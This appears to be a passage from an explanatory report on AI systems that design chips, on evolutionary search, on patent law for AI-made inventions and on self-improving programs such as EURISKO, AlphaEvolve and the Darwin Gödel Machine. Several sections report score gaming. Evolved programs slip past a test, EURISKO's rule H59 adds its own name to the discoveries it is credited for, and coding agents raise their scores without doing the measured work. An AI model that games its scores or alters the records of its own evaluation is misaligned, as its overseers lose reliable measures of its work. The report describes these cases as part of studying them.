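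Google's evidence comes mainly from its own chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of Google's AI processors, the TPUs, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. In a blind internal comparison on 20 blocks, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the rest. Outsiders can't repeat this test, and the licences for commercial tools forbid publishing such comparisons. Goldie and colleagues say the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, which is some evidence that the team was free to refuse them.

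Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Kahng helped to develop a rival placement method, Markov went to work for Synopsys, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company on the strength of AlphaChip. The public tests are the better evidence on whether AlphaChip beats older methods, and they suggest it doesn't. Its layouts can still be good enough to manufacture, as Google's record shows. Researchers also still treat people as the standard. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning how to score layouts from experts' examples, because quality also depends on things such as power delivery.

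### AI agents that design processors

AlphaChip only arranged parts that engineers had already designed, but other AI systems propose the circuits themselves. SlashGear's *World's First AI-Designed CPU Paves Way For 'Self-Evolving Machines'* describes a 2023 processor that one such system designed in about five hours, though it only matched an Intel i486SX, a chip decades older. Companies now use AI models on far more advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip for running AI models, as probably the strongest example yet manufactured. OpenAI's engineers were still responsible for the architecture, the chip's overall plan, while models suggested better circuits for its arithmetic. These circuits worked in the finished chip. OpenAI estimates that they saved about 13% of the gate area in one main unit and 10% in another, and that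 one redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller. That multiplier also finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

OpenAI's models also rewrote circuits for AMD's graphics processors, improving measures of power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing. In this kind of work, the existing circuit is a complete specification, and the model used Synopsys tools to verify that each rewrite behaved the same way. Engineers can therefore accept a new version without understanding why it is better.

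An agent that designs a circuit from scratch has no existing circuit to match, so far more depends on the requirements people write. In OpenAI's tests on two small open-source processors, models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. OpenAI suspects this was partly because the models could leave out features of the original that didn't earn points in the test.

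Design Conductor, an agent from the start-up Verkor, designed a complete small processor from a 219-word document in 12 hours. The document specified a simple processor and a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction. The agent wrote and reviewed a plan, then described each part in Verilog and tested it. Next, it ran programs on the whole design and compared every step with Spike, a standard simulator for that type of processor. One comparison revealed a wrong value in a register, which the agent traced to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump. After fixing the fault, it reworked the slow parts and used conventional tools to produce the layout.

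The processor runs at an estimated 1.48 gigahertz, short of the 1.6 specified in the document, and is about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011. Without the limit on clock cycles, the agent sometimes produced a much worse processor. It also once reasoned that fewer lines of code would make the circuit faster, which is true of some programs but not of circuits, because the lines describing a circuit all act at once. Krishna and colleagues, who sell the agent, conclude that experienced architects remain essential but expect the agent to do nearly all the other engineering. Nobody had manufactured the processor when Kishalaya Kundu described it in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*.

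A Berkeley team gave agents a harder job, improving BOOM, an open-source processor that researchers had worked on for over a decade. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) report that the agents' version executes 85% more instructions per clock cycle and can run at a 27% higher clock speed. Together these changes make it about 2.34 times as fast, but the chip is a third larger. The agents ran for less than a month without human intervention, but people had spent many months designing the process. They kept the tests where the agents couldn't see or change them, because agents otherwise find ways to score well without improving anything. When the gains per clock cycle levelled off, people changed the goal to total running time.

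The team ran a standard set of programs, over 30 trillion instructions, on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure to imitate another design. The test is impressive, but it only samples the processor's behaviour and doesn't prove the processor correct. The clock speed comes from software estimates for an old manufacturing process. BOOM was a university design that, despite years of work, still had room for easy improvements. AMD's engineers had already made most of those improvements in their own chips, which helps explain why the gains there were so much smaller.

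Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, says its AI agents produced a working FPGA version of its AI chip, Redwood, in under two weeks from a specification written by two people. A Russian report, *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), separates the measurements from the forecasts. On the FPGA, Redwood generated 12.1 tokens (pieces of text) a second with a small language model, against 28 for a comparable Nvidia product. The company forecasts 49 for a manufactured version, at about half the power. The forecast speed is almost exactly what Redwood would reach if its clock ran as fast as Nvidia's, so the advantage depends on a clock speed that no physical Redwood has achieved.

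In a later project, Frostbite, the company's agents chose the architecture too, while people picked the programs it had to run well. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that the agents first produced a 141-page plan, which the company later deleted because many of its numbers were physically impossible. The agents then wrote the specification in a language that a proof checker can read. The design did 6.02 times as much work per unit of energy as a conventional processor on the ten programs used to tune it, and 3.83 times as much on fifteen others, which is the fairer comparison. Both figures come from simulation, and the company won't name the conventional processor.

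Even experienced teams rarely get a chip to work the first time it is manufactured. In a 2026 industry survey cited in WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development*, only 5% of respondents said their chip had worked the first time, down from 14.4% two years earlier. The survey's leader warned against blaming any single cause.

Goldie and Mirhoseini want to speed up the whole loop. Their company, Ricursive Intelligence, raised $335 million within months of its start. Ricursive Intelligence (2025) describes a cycle in which AI models design chips and those chips train better models. According to Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, the company has started with the later steps of chip design, from synthesis to the final checks, after people have settled the architecture and written the description. Goldie thinks that if a new chip took a week to design instead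 of a year or two, people could afford specialized chips for many more purposes.

Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that Ricursive lays out a whole chip at once instead of block by block, and that the founders promised to give details later. In November 2026 the company released Ripple-65B, a general-purpose version of the AI model it uses for chips. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports good results for a model of its size, but the tests measured how well it writes software.

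## Designs found by computer search, and who counts as their inventor

Engineers asked for a smaller multiplier for the Jalapeño chip, but OpenAI's models designed it. People have long asked whether a machine can originate anything in a case like this. Ada Lovelace answered no in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could not anticipate new truths. She accepted that people might not know the result of a calculation in advance, since they only had to know its steps. They might invent formulas at random to see what numbers came out, though she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement".

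Turing (1950) took up two versions of Lovelace's objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught. The second, which he thought was better, was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had guessed what they would do instead of working it out carefully. He expected critics to reply that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine.

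This answers the retort, but surprise is a poor sign of origination, since a burst pipe is surprising too. Turing's stronger point was that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Writing down an equation determines its solution, but the person who wrote it may not know what the solution is. Similarly, an engineer who specifies a goal and a way of scoring attempts may have determined which design is best without being any closer to having it. Proposing a design means finding it, and a computer can do that.

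Turing also suggested how to do this. He would program a child's mind instead of an adult's, teach it, change it and see whether the new version learned better. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who could find the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it. In most of the searches that engineers later built, a program judges each version and the changes are random.

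### How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search means finding designs by varying candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. An engineer who wanted a light, stiff bracket might set it up like this:

1. She writes a code in which any string of 0s and 1s describes some bracket, and a program that scores each bracket by its weight and by how far it bends under load.
2. The computer generates fifty strings at random. Nearly all of these brackets are useless, but a few are slightly less bad than the rest.
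3. It scores all fifty and picks parents for the next generation, giving the higher scorers more chances.
4. It makes new strings by joining the beginning of one parent to the end of another (crossover) and flipping a few bits at random (mutation).
5. It scores the new fifty and repeats the cycle until the scores stop rising or the engineer stops it.

The fourth step needs no knowledge of brackets. The engineer's knowledge goes into the first, where she decides what the strings can describe and what earns a high score. Her score must also reward small improvements. If it gave 1 to any bracket that held the load and 0 to all others, the first fifty would probably all get 0, and the computer would have no reason to prefer one to another. (Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar cycle, but an AI model proposes the changes.)

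### The circuit that told two tones apart

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) of the University of Sussex used this method on a real chip, an FPGA. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but he provided none, and many people thought it couldn't be done without one. Each of the chip's cells reacts within a few nanoseconds, while a single wave of either tone lasts at least tens of thousands of times longer.

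Thompson used a corner of the chip with 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it connected to, which allows 2<sup>1800</sup> settings, or about 10<sup>542</sup>. The search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 circuits, so it tried at most 250,000 of them. For each one, the equipment loaded the string into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. With *v* for that total, the score was

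$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{10}\,\left|\,k_1\sum_{1\text{ kHz bursts}}v\;-\;k_2\sum_{10\text{ kHz bursts}}v\,\right|$$

A circuit scored well if its output was high for one tone and low for the other. The vertical bars mean that either tone could produce the high output. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ are nearly equal, but Thompson had to measure them carefully. When he set both to 1, small quirks in the measurement raised the scores of circuits that merely passed the input through, and the search could not improve on them. His earlier experiments, which registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed altogether.

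The best of the first fifty circuits put out a constant 5 volts whichever tone it received. After 220 generations, the best one roughly copied the input. By generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and by 3,500 it looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests, while Thompson worked on something else.

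Thompson then fixed the cells' outputs one at a time to find out which cells mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them still made the circuit worse. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Digital circuit designers treat each gate as a switch that is either on or off, and they avoid arrangements where this isn't true. Thompson's search had no such rule, and it found a circuit that used the transistors' behaviour between on and off.

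The circuit worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures it was exposed to during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening, the output began to flicker. On another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. The search had scored circuits on only one part of one chip in one room, so to get a circuit that anyone could use elsewhere, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages.

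Thompson and a colleague later studied the circuit further but could not fully explain it. Within 200 nanoseconds after a pulse ended, the circuit registered how long the pulse had lasted, although every part they managed to monitor had been inactive during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could reproduce this. Their best guess was that charge slowly built up or leaked away somewhere on the chip. They did show that each pulse returned the circuit's logic to the same fixed state, so it was very unlikely to work for months and then fail. This gives some reassurance about a design nobody fully understands, but the analysis took far more skilled labour than the search.

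### An antenna in orbit and shapes on a chip

NASA engineers used evolutionary computer programs to design an antenna for the three small satellites of the Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. According to NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, they used two programs that described and scored antennas differently, and built the best design from each. During the tests that qualify hardware for flight, a change of launch vehicle meant the satellites would go into a much lower orbit, so the antennas had to cover different directions.

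The engineers changed little except the scores. Within a month they had evolved two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. NASA approved one of them, and when the satellites launched on 22 March 2006, it became the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The antenna looks like a bent paper clip. The team measured an early version and found that a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a conventional pair.

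The engineers turned the mission's requirements into a score, used a simulator to score the candidates, and then measured real antennas. Nobody could easily say why each bend had to be where it was, but this mattered less than with Thompson's circuit because the physics of a bent wire is well known. An antenna's job is also narrow enough to measure almost completely, by checking the signal at the right frequencies in every direction it has to cover.

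Karahan, Liu and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, used a related method on wireless chips. At the very high frequencies these chips use, the shape of the metal determines how it affects a signal. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* explains that engineers normally choose a shape from a set of templates and adjust its dimensions, and that the whole design can take years of expertise. The team's 2024 method divides the surface into small squares, each of which can be metal or empty. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2<sup>400</sup> patterns, about 10<sup>120</sup>, and simulating a single pattern is slow. The team therefore trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would behave, and used the predictions to guide the search.

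An engineer specifies what the structure must do to signals, and the method returns a layout in minutes. Karahan and colleagues demonstrate it on several structures and on complete broadband circuits. The layouts look like random blotches. The team was looking for such shapes, and *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, which Karahan, Shao and Sengupta published the same year, lists "non-intuitive designs" among its aims. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, has said that people cannot really understand the layouts, even though they can work better than conventional ones. He has also said that people still have to correct some of the tool's mistakes.

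The neural network is a fast substitute for the simulator, much as wire length was AlphaChip's substitute for speed and power. It can be wrong about patterns unlike those it was trained on. An engineer can catch such errors by fully simulating the finished layout and then measuring the chip, without knowing why the layout works.

### Circuits built from earlier circuits

Thompson's search and NASA's both started from nothing and ended with one design. Technology as a whole develops differently, because inventors build new devices out of old ones. Arthur and Polak (2004) simulated this process in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*. They chose logic circuits because a computer can tell whether a circuit does anything useful by checking its outputs. As Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution*, a computer would struggle to judge the usefulness of a combination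 of papermaking and the Haber process (which makes ammonia).

The simulation began with one part, a gate that outputs 1 unless both its inputs are 1. The computer wired parts together at random and checked the results against a list of needs that the researchers had drawn up, from basic operations such as "and" to circuits that add long numbers. If a combination met a need, the computer added it to the stock of parts. If it later found a simpler circuit for the same job, it used that instead.

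Some runs produced a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers within about 250,000 steps. Such a circuit has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. Sixteen inputs can take 2<sup>16</sup> combinations of values, and for each of these the 9 outputs could be anything, so the number of possible behaviours is

$$2^{\,9\times 2^{16}}\approx 10^{177{,}554}$$

In Arthur and Polak's computer experiment, blind guessing would never have found a circuit for addition, because only one of the possible functions is correct addition. But the computer had already built smaller adders from still simpler circuits, and it could reuse them. When Arthur and Polak removed the intermediate needs from the list, the complicated circuits no longer appeared. They compare this with biology, where complex features can evolve only if simpler ones are useful first.

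In the simulation, a machine built on its own inventions, and each useful circuit made the next easier to find. But this depended on a list of needs, graded in small steps, that people had written. They knew what an adder was and which smaller circuits would lead up to one. It is much harder to know which intermediate goals would help produce a technology that nobody has built yet.

### When the score is not what people meant

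Thompson's scoring rewarded the straight-through circuits for something he didn't want, but he noticed in time. Researchers in this field have many similar stories, but they usually fix the bug and leave it out of the paper. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) is a fact-checked collection of some of these stories.

In the 1990s, the Swedish engineer Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the cable that stops a landing aircraft. A simulator scored the programs, with higher scores for gentler braking. Some got perfect scores almost at once, which made him suspicious. They were braking so violently that the force was too large a number for the simulator to store, so it rolled over to zero and landings that would have wrecked the aircraft were scored as the gentlest possible.

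Charles Ofria, an American computer scientist, was studying small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, and he wanted to remove every mutation that made them copy faster. He ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The population still sped up, because the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and mutants that copied slowly with those numbers but fast with others survived and spread. Ofria then changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. After that, programs spread that did their speed-boosting work only some of the time, at random, so a fraction of them still passed the test.

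Correcting the simulator's arithmetic was enough to fix Feldt's bug. Ofria's problem was harder because any mutant that passed his test and then copied itself quickly left more descendants, so mutants kept evolving new ways to get past each version of the test. Both men noticed the problem because they looked at something besides the score. These anecdotes show that a high score can result from a fault in the scoring, but they were chosen because they are surprising, so they can't show how often searches go wrong.

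### Who the law counts as the inventor

A patent application has to name an inventor. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, began applying for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor and said it had devised both on its own. He claimed the patents for himself as the system's owner.

The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in August 2022, in Thaler v. Vidal. American patent law defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges took this to mean a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result, and held that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to patents on what it produced. Both courts took his account of DABUS as given, so neither decided whether it had invented anything. The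 British judges added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had called himself the inventor and DABUS a highly sophisticated tool.

Courts in Germany and Switzerland have since let Thaler do something close to that. In June 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor but accepted a form that named Thaler and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. In June 2025 a Swiss court refused to register DABUS as the inventor but allowed Thaler to be registered. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court rejected DABUS as an inventor in January 2025. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as inventor in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention deserves a patent.

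In the United States, the remaining question was how much a person must contribute when AI helps. In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told its examiners to apply the factors that courts use to decide whether someone is a joint inventor. It withdrew this advice in November 2025. The office now considers those factors the wrong ones because an AI system can't be an inventor and so can't be a joint one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Scraps Biden-Era AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance* (2025). USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) applies the same standard to every invention, with or without AI. The law firm Fredrikson's *Revised Artificial Intelligence Guidance in Play; so Now What?* compares the new status of AI with that of textbooks and lab equipment.

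Patent lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions, and attribute the difference to a new administration that wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. They are probably right about the law, since the USPTO says it has not created a new standard. But a change of emphasis can affect which applications succeed.

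The standard is conception, which American courts define as forming in one's mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Thompson's circuit would be an awkward case because before the search he had a goal and a score, but no idea of the circuit. If he had wanted a patent, he might have argued that he conceived the circuit when he saw the search's result and recognised that it worked. He wouldn't have had to explain the unconnected cells, because American law doesn't require inventors to know why their inventions work. But a textbook doesn't give its reader a finished circuit, so treating AI as another piece of equipment doesn't settle whether recognising a machine's design counts as conceiving it.

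## Programs that improve AI software

Thompson's search program improved a circuit, but its method of searching stayed the same throughout. Since the 1970s, researchers have also tried to build programs that improve AI software, including the programs' own code. These programs differ mainly in how much of that software they can change.

### EURISKO and its rules of thumb

In 1976, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, introduced a program called the Automated Mathematician (AM). It started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for making new concepts. One heuristic suggested looking for extreme examples. When AM applied it to divisors, it arrived at the numbers with only two, the primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even, which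 don't exist. The journalist George Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat decided that rules about sets worked poorly for numbers, and that the program needed to find new rules for itself.

In his next program, EURISKO, Lenat stored the rules in the same form as every other concept, so that rules could change rules. Lenat (1983) admits in *EURISKO* that the results were terrible for years. Each rule consisted of big blocks of code, and almost any change to a block broke it. He got useful new rules only after dividing the blocks into small labelled pieces, which cut the average block from 60 lines to 3.

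EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game with a national tournament. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat, who had never played, typed in 146 concepts from the game. The program designed fleets, simulated about 10,000 battles between them, and used the differences between winners and losers to write new design rules.

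Most players brought about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun, which the game's designers had calculated was the best possible fleet. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 50 ships and destroyed the whole enemy fleet. It won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules, but a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he won a third time.

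Many of EURISKO's ideas exploited oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to a real navy.

Every morning Lenat read the night's results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and added that "neither party could have won alone". The victories are good evidence that the fleets were strong, because other people ran the tournament, but the division of credit is his own estimate. He kept the source code private during his lifetime. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how it later turned up in public archives.

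EURISKO gave each rule a "worth" of up to 1,000, which rose when the rule led to something useful. One new rule, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat found that when a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally set aside a small section of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. Unlike Ofria's mutants, which had got past a test without altering it, H59 changed the records that its own score depended on.

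EURISKO could also rewrite the code that decided what it worked on next, but Lenat reported that this always caused bugs. The program found no powerful new rules for set theory or number theory. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Ken Haase remarked that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM.

### The Gödel machine, which needs a proof

EURISKO tried new rules and judged them by their results. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

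The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and another that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, statements that it takes as true. These describe its hardware, its own initial code, what people know about its surroundings, and how it earns reward. The proof searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

$$E[\text{future reward}\mid \text{switch now}]\;>\;E[\text{future reward}\mid \text{keep the old code and go on searching}]$$

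where *E* stands for the expected value. Once it finds both, the machine switches to the new code, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

A rewrite that helps a little today might prevent the machine from making a much better one tomorrow. The right-hand side of the inequality, the value of keeping the old code, includes the chance of finding that better rewrite, so the proof has to show that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite that passes this test globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources. The guarantee is only as good as the axioms, however. If people define the reward badly, the machine will make changes that provably help it reach the wrong goal.

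Nobody has run a Gödel machine on a problem of practical size. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would miss some real improvements. Time and memory are more practical limits, because the machine can't use an improvement without enough of both to find the proof.

It is also hard to write suitable axioms, because nobody has an exact description of how an AI model will respond to a change in the software around it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which seems obviously useful to an agent that writes code. The tool may confuse the agent if it was designed for a different setup, so the only way to find out whether it helps is to try it.

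Bas Steunebrink, who had worked on the idea with Schmidhuber, was still trying to build a Gödel machine ten years after it was proposed, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that nobody could build a workable version until powerful AI agents arrived. But the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems it lists, relies on tests instead of a proof.

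### Searching for better neural networks

In the 2010s, researchers automated the narrower job of choosing a neural network's architecture, which AI specialists had been doing by hand. The architecture, which is set before training, includes the number of layers, their sizes and the connections between them. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one network to design others. The designing network wrote a description of an architecture, and the computer built that network, trained it and measured its accuracy on examples not used in training. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that AlphaChip later used, then adjusted the designing network, using this accuracy as the score.

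One test was CIFAR-10, in which a program sorts small photographs into ten classes. The best machine-designed network had an error rate of 3.65%, which was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best similar network designed by people, and was about 5% faster. The search used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). One such processor would have needed 46 to 61 years.

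Other researchers soon found ways to search that needed less computation, including one called ENAS. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared ENAS with choosing architectures at random and stopping the training of weak ones early. Random choice did at least as well on CIFAR-10 and on a standard test of predicting English text. The results were better still when all the random candidates shared one set of weights, which avoids training each from scratch.

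If random choice does this well, much of the credit must belong to the people who selected the building blocks for the search. Li and Talwalkar's result shows, as annealing did for AlphaChip, that a new search method needs to be compared with a simple one. It doesn't show that Zoph and Le's original, compute-intensive method was useless, because Li and Talwalkar didn't test it. Architecture search also didn't form much of a feedback loop, since a network that sorts photographs better doesn't help design networks.

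### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is an evolutionary search in which an AI language model proposes changes to a program. Google used it, for example, to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. Each job needs some processor time and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory first, its spare processors sit idle. A short program rates the available machines for each new job, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better version of that program, as follows:

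1. An engineer writes a description of the problem, a simple program that already works, and an evaluator, which is another program that scores any version. For the data centres, the evaluator simulated past workloads.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better versions found so far and includes them in a prompt to the language model, which belongs to Google's Gemini family.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
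4. The computer runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions and goes back to step 2.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that a version must be both correct and highly ranked to go back into the collection. The system can also divide the collection into "islands" that evolve separately, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.

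Language models make this search much more practical for software. Lenat found that random changes to a large program nearly always cause an error, whereas a model trained on a great deal of code is much more likely to propose code that runs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same division of work in mathematics, where the model generates the variations and the user typically provides the evaluator.

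Alexander Novikov and his colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that the new rule for assigning jobs recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google chose the rule over an alternative based on a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and the chip's designers checked that the new version was correct. The team acknowledged that conventional synthesis software also found the same saving later in the design process.

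The third result is the closest to self-improvement. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, a kind of arithmetic used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped speed up the training of the models its own successor would run on.

Outsiders can test the method, although they can't repeat Google's internal measurements. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same type matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

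### Why a saving of one per cent is not a runaway loop

Amdahl's formula explains why a 23% faster operation led to a saving of only 1%. If the operation took up a share *p* of the training time, then

$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right)=0.01,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx 0.05$$

Even an instantaneous version would have saved only about 5%. To save more, AlphaEvolve has to find improvements in other parts of the training.

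Suppose it does, and each new Gemini helps it to cut another 1% from the training time. Training time would halve after 69 generations, or about 35 years at two generations a year. The loop would run away only if each round made the next one noticeably bigger or quicker. A 1% cut in training time gives Google the same model slightly sooner, or a slightly better one for the same money, and there is no reason to think that either would make AlphaEvolve's next discovery much larger. Novikov and his colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each round of the loop takes months.

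Small savings are valuable to a company with Google's computing bills, and they can add up. A single result is evidence of a working improvement loop, but it can't show whether later gains will be bigger.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve's language model and the search program around it stay the same during a search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, designed by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and their colleagues, an AI agent edits its own code, which includes its tools, its instructions and the order in which it does things, but its underlying language model doesn't change.

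The first agent had little more than the ability to run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few offspring. The chosen agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. A new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

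Zhang and colleagues ran this process for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. They tested the agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks in Python, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents could now view and replace part of a file instead of the whole, try a task several times, and have a language model choose the best attempt.

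Two comparison runs tested which parts of the system mattered. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so better agents never improved the others. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This result is the most direct evidence of recursive improvement, because it suggests that agents which were better at programming were also better at improving agents. The other run had no archive. The system made each new agent by modifying the latest one that still worked, so a bad change made the next improvement harder. In the full system, the path to the best agent passed through two versions that scored worse than their parents.

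The scores call for some caution because the system chose its best agents using the same tasks on which they were scored. On Polyglot, the winner solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full set. Tests on different tasks are more reliable. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the original agent, so it had gained some general skill. The gain was much smaller for the best agent from the Polyglot run, which solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine also sometimes found ways to raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

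Zhang and colleagues also put a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both the first agent and the best one. The first agent scored 19.0%, no better than before, while the best agent rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. So the code around a model can greatly affect how well the model performs, but part of the final score came from a better model that the agents did not make.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues left changing these rules, and retraining the model, for future work. They ran the agents in an isolated computing environment with time limits and recorded every change.

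### Successors

Several newer systems change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left unchanged. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its whole line of descendants. If one agent scores 40% but its offspring do no better, while another scores 30% and has offspring that reach 50%, the second is the better one to build on. This addresses a weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is built on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming tasks will also be good at improving agents.

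Live-SWE-agent, also in the survey, changes its tools while working on a task, so it doesn't need a long search beforehand. Of these systems, Hyperagents, from 2026, can edit the most. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that its agents can rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves, and that this has produced gains in more than one field. Lenat wanted EURISKO to do something similar with its control code, but every attempt led to bugs. Today's language models write code far better than EURISKO's heuristics did, which probably explains much of the difference.

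### A goal that a computer can score

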